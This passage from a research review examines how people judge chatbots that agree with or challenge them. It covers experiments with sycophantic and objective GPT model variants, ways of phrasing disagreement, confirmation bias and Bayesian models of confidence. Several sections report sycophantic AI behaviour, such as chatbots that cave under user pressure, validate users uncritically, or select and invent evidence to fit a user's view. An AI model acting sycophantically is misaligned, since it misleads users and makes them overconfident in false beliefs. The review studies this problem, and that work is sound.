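People often switched in these experiments. In *Sensemaking and AI*, di Prisco and Dello Russo (2026) tested whether switching depends on how well people's own reasoning has been working. Participants solved number puzzles whose solutions all followed a rising pattern. After the third puzzle, the researchers told some participants they were right and others they were wrong, regardless of their answers. The fourth puzzle gave 4, 12 and 28 with gaps to fill, which most people would complete as 4, 12, 20, 28, 36. An AI that participants believed to be 70 percent accurate suggested 40 instead of 20, which breaks the rising pattern.

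Among the 93 people who saw this suggestion, those who had just been told they were right had about 5.5 times the odds of rejecting it without serious thought. Those who had just been told they were wrong had about three times the odds of accepting it. In a second study, 50 students thought aloud while solving the puzzles, and 11 of the 12 who dismissed the suggestion almost immediately had been told their previous answer was right. *Are we more likely to believe AI when it is wrong?*, a summary from di Prisco's business school, IESEG, describes people whose expectations are confirmed as "often assuming the AI is malfunctioning".

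In a third study, the opposite reaction hurt performance. All participants had been told that their previous answer was wrong. Of those who then saw an absurd suggestion that fitted no pattern, 65 percent solved the last puzzle, compared with 89.7 percent of those who saw no suggestion. IESEG adds that blind acceptance is even stronger when the AI's output is absurd, but the evidence for this is thin, because the difference from a sensible suggestion was significant only after the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. All three studies are small, and the odds ratio of 5.5 could plausibly be anything from about 2 to 14.

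Still, the conditions for quick dismissal resemble those of the Michigan study, where nothing gave participants reason to doubt their choice until the AI challenged it. Someone whose chatbot has agreed with them for weeks is in a similar position. If that agreement works like the good news in the puzzles, they may take the chatbot's first objection for a glitch. Di Prisco and Dello Russo didn't test this, but an experiment could vary how often a chatbot agrees with people before it objects.

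## How users judge a chatbot that challenges them

The Michigan participants who read a challenge may have thought less of the AI because it disagreed with them or because of how it disagreed. Several experiments help separate these explanations, and some also tested whether a chatbot that people like less has less influence on them.

### Four versions of one chatbot

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their hidden instructions:

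- The *objective* version had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, point out poor reasoning and keep its position unless the user gave it a real reason to change. They also asked for a tone that was "direct and respectful, not combative", without unnecessary praise.
- The *baseline* version had no extra instructions.
- The *soft-sycophantic* version had to affirm the user first, raise any concerns gently and move towards the user's view if they pushed back.
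- The *hard-sycophantic* version could never tell users they were wrong.

The researchers first ran each version through published tests.

| Measure | Objective | Baseline | Soft | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge questions answered correctly | 53% | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| Correct answers after repeated pressure from a user | 82% | 60% | 45% | 9% |
| Replies that validated the user in social situations | 50% | 78% | 94% | 94% |
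| Replies that accepted the user's framing | 20% | 50% | 59% | 72% |
| Conflicts in which it told both sides they were not at fault | 19% | 25% | 41% | 63% |

The instructions barely affected the model's general knowledge but had a large effect on whether it kept to a correct answer under pressure. Even the baseline version was fairly sycophantic. On one set of opinion questions, its answer matched the user's stated view 72 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for the objective version and about 50 percent expected from a model unaffected by the user's view.

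Next, 200 US adults each discussed three statements with one of the versions: that social media companies should moderate content more strongly, that a four-day workweek should become standard, and that governments should ban single-use plastics. On five-point scales, they rated the objective version 0.7 to 0.8 points lower for respect than each of the others and roughly half a point lower for satisfaction. They also trusted it half a point less than the baseline version. It still averaged 3.66 for respect and 3.76 for satisfaction, both above the middle of the scale.

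The two sycophantic versions scored no better than the baseline, which fits the earlier evidence that people don't much want extra sycophancy. This result also suggests that the ratings in the Michigan study were lower partly because people marked the chatbot down for disagreeing, and not just because the other group marked it up for agreeing. But the baseline agreed with people so often that it is a poor substitute for a neutral chatbot.

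The objective version's instructions asked for independent judgement and also for a brief, plain style, so Naveed and Fain can't say which part of its behaviour lowered its ratings. Their results also don't show that people prefer wrong answers, because the accuracy scores come from separate tests and the three policy statements have no correct answer.

### Confidence that fell for a minority

Participants changed their opinion rating in 36 to 39 percent of discussions, whichever version they talked to. Their confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points, with no significant difference between versions. Much as in the Michigan study, a chatbot that pushed back was, on average, no worse for people's confidence.

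The result is different when Naveed and Fain count the discussions after which confidence fell. Confidence fell after 13.9 percent of discussions with the objective version and 3.6 percent of those with the baseline. After adjustment for people's starting views, the odds of a fall were about five times as high with the objective version, with an interval from 1.9 to 13.6. The interval is wide because falls were rare. If the four groups were about the same size, the percentages represent roughly 20 and five discussions.

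Researchers who test many outcomes will find some apparent effects by chance, so they apply corrections that set a stricter standard for significance. The difference between the objective and baseline versions remained significant after a correction for comparing six pairs of versions. But the test of whether the four versions differed overall gave a p-value of 0.056 after correction for the number of outcomes, slightly above the usual 0.05 cutoff for significance.

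Another reason for caution is that confidence also fell in 9.7 percent of discussions with the hard-sycophantic version, which had instructions never to contradict anyone. The baseline figure may have been unusually low. Confidence fell in only about four more discussions per hundred with the objective version than with the hard-sycophantic one.

Still, the Michigan study may have had a minority like this that its average doesn't show. The researchers could check by comparing how many participants' ratings fell after a challenge with how many fell after agreement. They might well find more such people than Naveed and Fain did, because everyone in Michigan's challenge group read a challenge, whereas Naveed and Fain's objective version challenged people only when it found something to object to.

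Naveed and Fain also tested whether a less agreeable chatbot gives more useful help. Another 198 people wrote two emails, one about receiving the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them after at least two rounds of feedback. People with the objective version added about 15 words to their drafts, compared with seven to nine for the others. An AI grader that was not told which version each person had used scored the revised emails about 0.3 points out of 5 higher on average, and final quality did not differ significantly between versions. The emails were simple and nearly two-thirds of the participants described their English as advanced, which left little for franker criticism to improve.

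### Three weeks of regular conversations

People might come to value a chatbot that annoys them at first. Ibrahim and colleagues could look for this in their three-week study, in which participants in the AI groups had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o. The researchers chose topics where uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. They made the challenging version by inserting a hidden exchange in which the user asked it to point out flaws and contradictions in their reasoning. All three versions had the same instructions on tone, which makes the study a better test of disagreement itself than Naveed and Fain's, although the tone may still have differed.

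People felt less understood by the challenging version than by the sycophantic one. They also found it less helpful, felt less good after talking to it and were less inclined to act on its advice. The paper reports that people felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic and neutral versions over the three weeks, but reports no such increase for the challenging one. The versions did not differ, however, in their effect on people's emotional well-being.

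The sycophantic version also scored higher than the neutral one on all of these ratings. Naveed and Fain may have missed this effect of agreement because their baseline was already agreeable.

A chatbot's agreement may make people less satisfied with their social interactions outside the chat. People who used the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with real-world interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people who used the neutral one, though they spent no less time with others. Users of the neutral version felt more understood by people than by the AI, by 0.56 points, but this gap was only 0.13 points among users of the sycophantic version. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding from a chatbot makes friends and family seem less satisfying. The data fit this account, since the narrower gap statistically accounted for about 41 percent of the difference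 in satisfaction. But the researchers did not vary the gap directly, and they had classed satisfaction as an exploratory measure in advance. They also compared the sycophantic version only with the neutral one, so the result doesn't show whether regular challenges would make human company *more* satisfying.

In a separate experiment, 500 people had a short conversation with each version and then picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to. The sycophantic version was the most popular, chosen by 54.6 percent, which is in line with the Stanford finding that people prefer an AI that affirms them. The reported test statistic implies that the other two versions drew about 25 and 20 percent, so at least about a fifth of participants chose the challenging one. Those participants were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice, while those who chose the sycophantic version tended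 to say it understood them best.

People can also find a challenge useful without enjoying it. Lee reports that participants in Hall and Hart's experiment on relationship problems liked the validating chatbot more, but those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more. They also wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth. The challenging AI in the Michigan study might have scored higher if researchers had asked participants whether its response was useful.

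### When agreement seems insincere

Agreement can also lower people's opinion of a chatbot if it looks like flattery. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with one of four versions of GPT-4o. Two versions began with a balanced overview and then shifted to supporting the participant's view, while the other two kept presenting both sides. Within each pair, one praised the participant and the other was neutral in tone. Participants then rated how authentic the chatbot seemed on a scale from 1 to 7.

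| | Shifted to agree | Kept presenting both sides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Praised the participant | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral tone | 4.09 | 3.71 |

When the chatbot praised participants as it shifted towards their view, the shift looked fake. One person compared the chatbot to a "yes man", and 26 expressed some suspicion about it. Without praise, the same shift seemed more authentic than staying balanced. A participant in this group thought the chatbot agreed because "I was making good points", although it was going to agree regardless of who was arguing.

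Sun and Wang conclude that flattering agreement reduces trust and neutral agreement increases it. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Their analysis links the chatbot's behaviour to authenticity and authenticity to trust, but does not report a direct effect of the combination of agreement and tone on trust. The standard errors also suggest that neither the 0.48-point drop with praise nor the 0.38-point rise without it would be significant alone. The study does support the claim that the effect of agreeing depends on tone. This is surprising because participants saw little difference between the tones, rating the praising versions 4.97 for friendliness and the neutral ones 4.81.

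The danger for users is agreement that doesn't sound like flattery, which is also how most of the endorsements in the Stanford tests sounded. Among people who began with a positive or negative view of self-driving cars, 73 percent kept or strengthened it after talking to the neutral version that shifted to agree, compared with 57 percent after the neutral version that stayed balanced. (Sun and Wang treat this comparison as exploratory.)

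However, people who talked to a version that kept presenting both sides reported more *reactance*, the irritation and fault-finding people show when they feel someone is trying to restrict their choices. Praise made no significant difference to reactance. A chatbot can therefore provoke some resistance just by repeatedly mentioning the other side, even if it never says the user is wrong.

### Whether seeming like a machine reduces influence

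The Michigan participants called the challenging AI "machine-like". Their description resembles what Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar call the negative machine heuristic, a belief that machines lack human intuition and can't make subjective judgements. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, 477 people asked a supposed AI health assistant one question and received false information, some of it absurd, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). When the assistant was more conversational, people held the negative machine heuristic less strongly and found the information more credible.

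Four experiments by Sidney Scott-Sharoni suggest that people may take an objection more seriously when a chatbot sounds like a machine, according to Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend*. In one, people answered trivia questions, saw an AI's answer and could change their own. The more humanlike they thought the AI was, the less often they changed their answers. In another, people made moral decisions, such as what to do when a restaurant undercharges them, with advice from a voice. They liked the humanlike voice better but followed the robotic one more.

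Scott-Sharoni attributes the findings to automation bias, the tendency to see machines as more objective than people. In a game where players could cooperate with an AI or turn against it, people cooperated less over time with a humanlike AI, while cooperation with a robotic one stayed steady. This seems to reflect resentment more than perceived objectivity. In the last experiment, a driving simulation, people did not consistently obey either kind of AI, so the university's summary that humanlike AI was less effective "across all experiments" overstates the results. The article gives no sample sizes or effect sizes. The trivia result is a correlation, and people who were confident in their own answers may have rated the AI differently for other reasons.

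Both sets of results can be right because the studies measured different things. Liao and Sundar asked people how credible some information was, and most of those people probably had no firm view for the assistant to contradict. Scott-Sharoni recorded whether people gave up an answer or followed advice. The subject of the question may matter too, since people can reasonably think that a machine's lack of feeling helps with trivia but is a handicap in deciding whether to forgive a partner. The restaurant bill was also a moral question, but it had a more obvious right answer than Michigan's dilemmas.

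Other evidence also suggests that seeming like a machine doesn't have to reduce a chatbot's influence. *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) reports a study in which an AI weakened people's questionable beliefs whether they thought it was a machine or a person. This fits the Stanford result on AI labels and Tomaino's finding that people argue back less with an AI.

Some participants may have rated the AI as "machine-like" just to express that it didn't take their side, so the Michigan ratings are weak evidence that the challenge failed because the AI seemed like a machine.

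### Ways of disagreeing that researchers have tested

The most direct test of wording changes only how a reply expresses its verdict. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people posts from r/AmITheAsshole, the Reddit forum used in the Stanford tests. Each post came with two replies that both blamed the poster. One was the original, written by a person or an AI, and the other was a rewrite in more *receptive* language. A receptive reply acknowledges the other person's perspective, points to areas of agreement and hedges its claims, while still disagreeing. For example, a receptive reply to someone who skipped a sister's wedding might say that the months of arguments beforehand sound exhausting, and that missing the ceremony was still wrong.

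People rated the receptive rewrites of human replies 1.50 points higher than the originals on a seven-point scale. For AI replies, the gain was only 0.13 points. The rewrites changed the language by a similar amount in both cases, so the gains probably differed because the originals did. Replies on the forum are often harsh or say little beyond the verdict, while chatbots are usually polite already. Participants also thought the poster would be more likely to listen to the receptive reply. But they were onlookers, and a poster who has just learned they were in the wrong may care less about phrasing than a stranger does.

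The small gain for AI replies is evidence against the idea that better wording would remove the penalty for disagreement. Naveed and Fain's objective version scored 0.8 points lower for respect, on a shorter scale, even though its instructions already asked it to be respectful. However, it may have had more room to improve than the replies in Isley's experiment, because it validated users far less often than the baseline did, and validation helps make disagreement sound receptive.

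That overlap is also a problem for tests of sycophancy. When Isley and colleagues had an AI make human replies more receptive, the verdict stayed the same in 98 percent of cases, but the new versions scored as much more sycophantic on common measures. Training a chatbot to score well on those measures could make it ruder when it disagrees, without making it disagree more often.

A developer who only asks for warmth runs the opposite risk, because Isley and colleagues found that instructions to be more receptive can also make a model defer more to the user. The soft-sycophantic version in Naveed and Fain's study earned good ratings but kept only 45 percent of its answers correct under pressure, though its instructions also told it to give way. Isley and colleagues made replies more receptive without making them more deferential by anchoring the model to its own independent judgement before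 asking for receptive language.

Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether a chatbot's manner affects how well it persuades people as well as how they rate it. In two experiments, 1,035 US adults chatted with an AI that argued against their most extreme view on gun regulation, energy, the budget deficit or aid to Ukraine. One version was blunt, while another used receptive language and ended each message with active listening, such as asking a question about the participant's view. A control group talked about firefighters.

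Both versions of the chatbot made people's views more moderate than those of the control group, by 0.28 standard deviations for the blunt version and 0.27 for the one that listened. The chatbot's manner made no detectable difference to opinions. But people who talked to the listening version felt warmer towards those who disagreed with them, were more ready to admit the limits of their own knowledge, and were more willing to talk again with both the AI and human opponents.

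Part of this advantage came from avoiding harm. In the first experiment, people who talked to a version that was receptive but did not use active listening felt almost exactly as warm towards their opponents as people who chatted about firefighters. Warmth was about half a standard deviation lower among those who talked to the blunt version. The researchers found no difference between receptive language with and without active listening, and dropped the simpler version from the second experiment. There is therefore good evidence that the combination works, but not that asking questions helps on its own.

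Presenting several views is gentler than arguing for one, and it had mixed results. Song and colleagues' balanced chatbot earned more trust than the opposing one but changed fewer minds. Sun and Wang's balanced versions caused more reactance than the ones that agreed, although participants often appreciated the balance when it came with praise. Thirteen of their participants said they liked hearing other viewpoints from a chatbot that had first acknowledged theirs.

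Some people object to any challenge they didn't ask for. *Polite But Boring?* (2026), which compared styles of chatbot feedback, quotes a participant who "did not need a lesson on spending" and another who found it strange that a chatbot questioned their decision not to vote. A reply about food made a third participant feel so ashamed that they probably would not have eaten. A chatbot could ask whether the user wants an objection before giving one, but none of these experiments tried that.

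Sun and Wang make several other proposals that they did not test. They suggest that a chatbot should reveal when it is adapting its position to the user. This disclosure resembles the warning labels that lowered trust without clearly reducing influence. They would also let users adjust how far a chatbot adapts to them, but more than half of the people in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment chose the sycophantic version when given a choice. Finally, they suggest that the chatbot occasionally ask users whether they can think of any counterarguments. Users might have less reason to resent the AI for objections they came up with themselves.

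## Explanations for an unequal response to agreement and disagreement

If people reason consistently, those who become more confident when an AI agrees with them should become less confident when it disagrees. Participants in the Michigan study became more confident when the AI agreed, but did not clearly become less confident when it disagreed, and they thought less of the AI that challenged them. Psychologists have several explanations for this kind of pattern, most of them much older than chatbots. Judging these explanations requires a standard for how much confidence should change.

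### What probability theory requires

A person's confidence before a chatbot responds should equal the average confidence they expect to have afterward, weighted by how likely they think each response is. If they expect to become more confident whether the chatbot agrees or disagrees, they already have reason to be more confident.

Let P(C) be the probability that a choice is right, and let r be any response the AI might give. By Bayes' rule, confidence after that response is P(r | C) × P(C) / P(r). The average confidence is the sum of these values, each multiplied by P(r), the chance of receiving that response. P(r) cancels, and the probabilities P(r | C) sum to 1, so the average equals P(C), the original confidence.

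Suppose a woman expects an AI to agree with her 80 percent of the time. If agreement adds 2 points to her confidence, disagreement must subtract 8, because 0.8 × 2 = 0.2 × 8. The more she expects agreement, the less it should raise her confidence and the more disagreement should lower it.

If the Michigan participants expected the chatbot to agree at least half the time, probability theory implies that disagreement should have lowered their confidence at least as much as agreement raised it. But the participants gave ratings on a scale, not probabilities. Someone who chooses 6 out of 7 for their decision to forgive a partner may be reporting how committed they are, and probability theory has no rule for how commitment should change.

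The challenge may also have been weaker than people expected. Suppose the woman expects agreement 80 percent of the time, a weak objection 10 percent and a strong one 10 percent. If agreement adds 2 points and a weak objection changes nothing, a strong one must subtract 16 points. An experiment that showed her only agreement or weak objections would produce the Michigan pattern even though her reasoning was consistent.

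### Doubting the AI and doubting oneself

Thinking less of an AI because it disagrees can be reasonable. *Dimensions of Disagreement* (Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) points out that people who receive advice learn from it and also learn about the adviser.

Suppose someone is 80 percent sure of a choice and consults an AI that is equally likely to be informed or guessing. An informed AI agrees with 90 percent of right choices and 10 percent of wrong ones, while a guessing AI agrees half the time.

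1. An informed AI would disagree with this person 26 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9). A guessing AI would disagree 50 percent of the time.
2. Disagreement is therefore more likely to come from a guessing AI. The chance that the AI is informed falls from 50 percent to 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.50), or about 34 percent.
3. Allowing for both kinds of AI, the chance of disagreement is 30 percent if the choice is right and 70 percent if it is wrong. Confidence should fall to (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or about 63 percent.

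Agreement should raise the person's confidence by 10 points, to about 90 percent. Disagreement should lower it by 17 points, even though the person is right to think less of the AI after it disagrees.

People could depart from this in several ways. The table compares correct reasoning with two mistakes.

| How the person treats the response | Confidence after agreement | Confidence after disagreement |
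| --- | --- | --- |
| Weighs it correctly | 90% | 63% |
| Gives it a third of its proper weight | 84% | 75% |
| Revises their opinion of the AI, then counts the response again | 92% | 70% |

(A correctly weighed response multiplies or divides the odds that the choice is right by 7/3. In the second row, the person uses the cube root of that number.)

The last row shows what happens if source discounting goes too far. After the AI disagrees, the person lowers their estimate of the chance that the AI is informed to 34 percent. They then use the same disagreement again to judge their choice, as if 34 percent had been their estimate from the start. This mistake makes agreement slightly more influential than disagreement, when it should be less influential, but disagreement still lowers confidence by 10 percentage points. Confidence would stay at 80 percent only if the person became certain that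 the AI was guessing.

Source discounting can therefore reduce a fall in confidence but can't easily eliminate it. The evidence for source discounting from the experiments described earlier is also mixed. Students followed an AI less after seeing proof of its errors, but people who only had a lower opinion of an AI mostly followed its personal and moral advice just as much.

### Confirmation bias

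Confirmation bias is the tendency to accept evidence for one's existing view more readily than evidence against it. The classic experiment, reported in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979), involved 48 Stanford students, half selected because they supported capital punishment and half because they opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that capital punishment deterred murder and the other that it did not. On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters rated the study that favoured their view 3.2 points more convincing than the other, and opponents rated theirs 2.2 points more convincing. By the end, both groups reported that their original views had grown stronger.

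At first, however, the students gave the unwelcome study some weight. When supporters had seen only its result, they reported moving 0.7 points against capital punishment. They reported moving the other way only after reading about its methods and some criticisms of them. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found a similar process in two experiments. People spent longer examining arguments against their beliefs, tried harder to refute them and then judged them weaker.

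This account fits the whole pattern of results in the Michigan study. People may have accepted the agreeing response at face value, looked for faults in the challenging one and blamed the AI for the faults they found. The psychologist Raymond Nickerson's 1998 review, as summarised in *What's the Difference?*, identifies firm commitment and ambiguous evidence as two conditions that strengthen the bias. The Michigan participants had already made their choices, and their dilemmas had no correct answer. However, Tomaino and Jung found that people argue back less with an AI, which is a reason to expect the bias to be weaker with chatbots.

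Later research supports the finding that people rate evidence for their own side more favourably much better than it supports the idea that opposing evidence fails to move them. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) again found that people favoured essays on their own side. The two sides also reported moving further apart, but self-reports of change are less reliable than ratings taken before and after. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* concludes that moderate views do become more extreme after people read mixed evidence, but infrequently.

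Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, also criticized the 1979 experiment for having no control group. They repeated it as part of three large survey experiments. The 118 people who read the same mixture of evidence rated it much as the Stanford students had, and again reported that their views had moved further apart. But when Guess and Coppock compared people randomly assigned to different amounts of evidence for each side, supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence. *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* lists eight corrections to the published article, none of which changes this conclusion.

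People can evidently call an argument weak and still be influenced by it. The low ratings that participants in the Michigan study gave the AI that disagreed with them are therefore poor evidence that its disagreement had no effect.

*What's the Difference?* found a similar imbalance in its diagnosis experiment and attributes it partly to confirmation bias. Average confidence rose from 4.46 to 5.42 out of 7 after the AI confirmed a diagnosis, but fell only from 4.42 to 4.34 after it contradicted one. The small fall averages two opposite changes. When participants kept their diagnosis despite the contradiction, their confidence fell by 0.36 points. When they switched, as they did in 46 percent of these trials, they were 0.24 points more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one.

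The average therefore leaves out any confidence that people who switched had lost in their first answer. The 0.96-point rise is still much larger than the fall among those who kept their diagnosis, but the AI had affected those people least.

### Trusting or protecting one's own view

In a typical experiment on advice, people estimate a quantity, see another person's estimate, and then give a final answer. If a man guesses 100, his adviser guesses 200 and he settles on 130, he has given the advice a weight of 30 percent. People usually give their own view more weight than it deserves. One explanation, which Oktar and colleagues trace to a 2000 paper by Yaniv and Kleinberger, is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not the reasons for the adviser's.

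This explanation fits chatbots less well, because they usually give reasons. It also doesn't predict the Michigan imbalance. Someone who gives all advice too little weight gains less from agreement and loses less from disagreement, but the loss is still slightly larger than the gain (second row of the table).

Other work on advice comes closer to the Michigan result. *What's the Difference?* cites a 2015 paper by Schultze and colleagues, which found that advice close to a person's own estimate makes them more confident even if they barely change the estimate. This effect shrinks as the advice gets further from their estimate, and eventually disappears. Agreement may therefore reassure people while disagreement leaves their confidence unchanged. *What's the Difference?* also cites a 2020 experiment by Kappes and colleagues, in which people could adjust a bet on their own judgement after seeing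 a partner's. Agreement raised confidence more than disagreement lowered it, and people took account of how strongly a partner held an opinion only when it confirmed their own.

Another possibility is that people give more weight to good news than to bad. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* cites studies, including Eil and Rao (2011) and Möbius and colleagues (2021), in which people sometimes updated their beliefs this way. Being told that you handled a relationship well is good news about your judgement, so people may accept it readily and resist being told the opposite. But later experiments have had mixed results, and the news in the Michigan study was mild because the relationships were imaginary.

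People may also defend a choice because they have already made it. Admitting a mistake is uncomfortable, and finding fault with the AI lets them avoid doing so, which would explain both the steady confidence and the poor ratings. But answering first can't be enough to cause this, since participants in the diagnosis experiment also answered first. If this explanation is correct, the choice probably also has to matter to how people see themselves.

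### When confidence is a probability

None of these tendencies is universal, and in one recent experiment the imbalance was reversed. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, showed 377 US residents 160 photographs of faces. For each photograph, participants stated the probability that the person was over 21, saw an AI's view ("More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21") and could then revise their answer. The researchers rewarded participants for stating their real confidence by randomly picking one answer, from before or after the AI's view, and giving them a better chance of a $6 bonus the more accurate it was.

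When participants were at least 90 percent sure that someone was over 21 and the AI agreed, their answers changed by less than one point on average. When the AI disagreed, their average confidence fell from 97.6 to 77.6 percent. Among participants who were only 50 to 60 percent sure, confidence fell by about 8 points after disagreement.

The larger response to disagreement is what the expected-confidence rule predicts for people who are very sure, since their confidence can rise only a little but can fall a long way. The sizes of the changes are harder to justify. The AI correctly identified 83 percent of the people over 21 and 70 percent of those under 21. If its information were independent of the participant's, Bayes' rule would imply that disagreement should lower confidence by about 7 points for someone who started at 97.6 percent and about 32 points for someone who started at 55 percent.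 Participants lowered their confidence by more than this when they were nearly certain and by less when they were unsure.

The large falls in confidence may have been sensible. Participants' first answers favored the correct answer only 62 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the AI, so many of those who were nearly certain had no good reason to be. Telling half of the participants how accurate the AI was made little difference to how they revised their answers.

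Paying people doesn't explain why the result differs from Michigan's, because Kappes and colleagues also used bets and found that agreement mattered more. The result counts against any theory that people generally ignore an AI when it disagrees. But a stranger's age has nothing to do with the participant's values or self-image, so people may still protect choices that do.

### How agreement can mislead a consistent reasoner

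Two models from 2026 show that agreeable chatbots can make people overconfident even if those people weigh evidence for and against their view equally, because the evidence the chatbots supply is unbalanced.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) models a person who forms a hypothesis from some initial data and shares it with a chatbot. An unbiased chatbot would reply with examples drawn from the real world, but a sycophantic one draws them from the world as it would be if the hypothesis were true. The person doesn't know this and treats each example as independent evidence.

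Batista and Griffiths prove that belief in each hypothesis does not change when averaged over the hypotheses people might start with and the examples they might receive, which is another instance of the expected-confidence rule. People as a group learn nothing about the truth, but each person becomes more confident in whichever hypothesis they stated.

To test this, researchers asked 557 people to find the rule that produced the sequence 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people first guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2". In each of three rounds, participants stated a hypothesis, rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct, and received another sequence from a chatbot.

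| Sequences from the chatbot | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen to fit the participant's hypothesis | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Chosen by the baseline chatbot | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Chosen to contradict the participant's hypothesis | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The baseline chatbot raised confidence about as much as the one instructed to confirm people's guesses. Unlike in the Michigan study, contradiction lowered confidence by more than twice as much as confirmation raised it. But a decision to forgive someone can't be disproved the way the sequence 2, 8, 14 disproves "increases by 2". Participants could also change their hypothesis between rounds, so their two ratings weren't always about the same one. The fall in confidence after random numbers is the least reliable figure, because 16 percent of that group gave no final rating, compared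 with 2 percent of the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models longer conversations. The simulated user starts out undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each of 100 rounds, the user states an opinion and the chatbot reports one of two pieces of evidence, each with a 60 percent chance of pointing to the truth. In some rounds the chatbot picks at random, and in the rest it reports whatever best supports the user's stated opinion, inventing evidence if necessary.

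A user who trusts the chatbot multiplies the odds of the false claim by 1.5 for each report supporting it and divides them by 1.5 for each report against it. Twelve more reports for the claim than against it are enough to make the user 99 percent sure of it. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated conversations for each level of sycophancy. Users almost never became this sure of the false claim with an impartial chatbot, but half of them did with one that was always sycophantic. Sycophancy in even a tenth of the rounds measurably increased the risk.

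Preventing the chatbot from inventing evidence reduced the risk but did not eliminate it, because the chatbot could still choose which true facts to report. Users who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to estimate how often were also safer, but not immune. A chatbot that reported only true facts misled these users most easily, perhaps because selective reporting is harder to detect than invention. These results all come from simulations, so they show what could happen to an ideal reasoner, not how often it happens to people.

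Both models can explain why agreement raises confidence, but not why disagreement would fail to lower it. A user who suspected sycophancy should find disagreement especially informative. Suppose an AI agrees with 95 percent of right choices and 85 percent of wrong ones. Someone who knows this and is 80 percent sure of a choice should be about 82 percent sure after the AI agrees and about 57 percent sure after it disagrees.

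### Observations that would separate the explanations

The existing evidence is consistent with several explanations. Confirmation bias and a tendency to defend a choice already made fit the Michigan pattern best, but confidence could also have stayed unchanged, without any bias, because the chatbot's challenge was weak. Researchers could distinguish most of these explanations by changing one part of the experiment at a time and comparing the results with a no-AI control group.

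| Explanation | Change to the experiment | Result that would support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The challenge was weaker than people expected | Ask people what they expect, then vary the strength of the arguments | Confidence falls when the challenge is stronger than expected |
| Source discounting | Show some people that the AI has a good record before it disagrees | Confidence falls more among those people |
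| Too little weight on all advice | Compare both kinds of response with no response | Agreement and disagreement both have small effects |
| Confirmation bias through closer scrutiny | Give some people little time to look for flaws | Confidence falls more among those people |
| Defence of a choice | Present the same challenge before or after people choose | The challenge has more influence before they choose |

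Confirmation bias and a preference for good news are harder to separate, because people usually hope that they are right. Researchers would need cases in which people hope that they are wrong. Suppose a woman believes that her partner is cheating, and an AI argues that her evidence is thin. A preference for good news should make her readily less confident in her suspicion. Confirmation bias should make her resist the argument, even though she would like it to be true.
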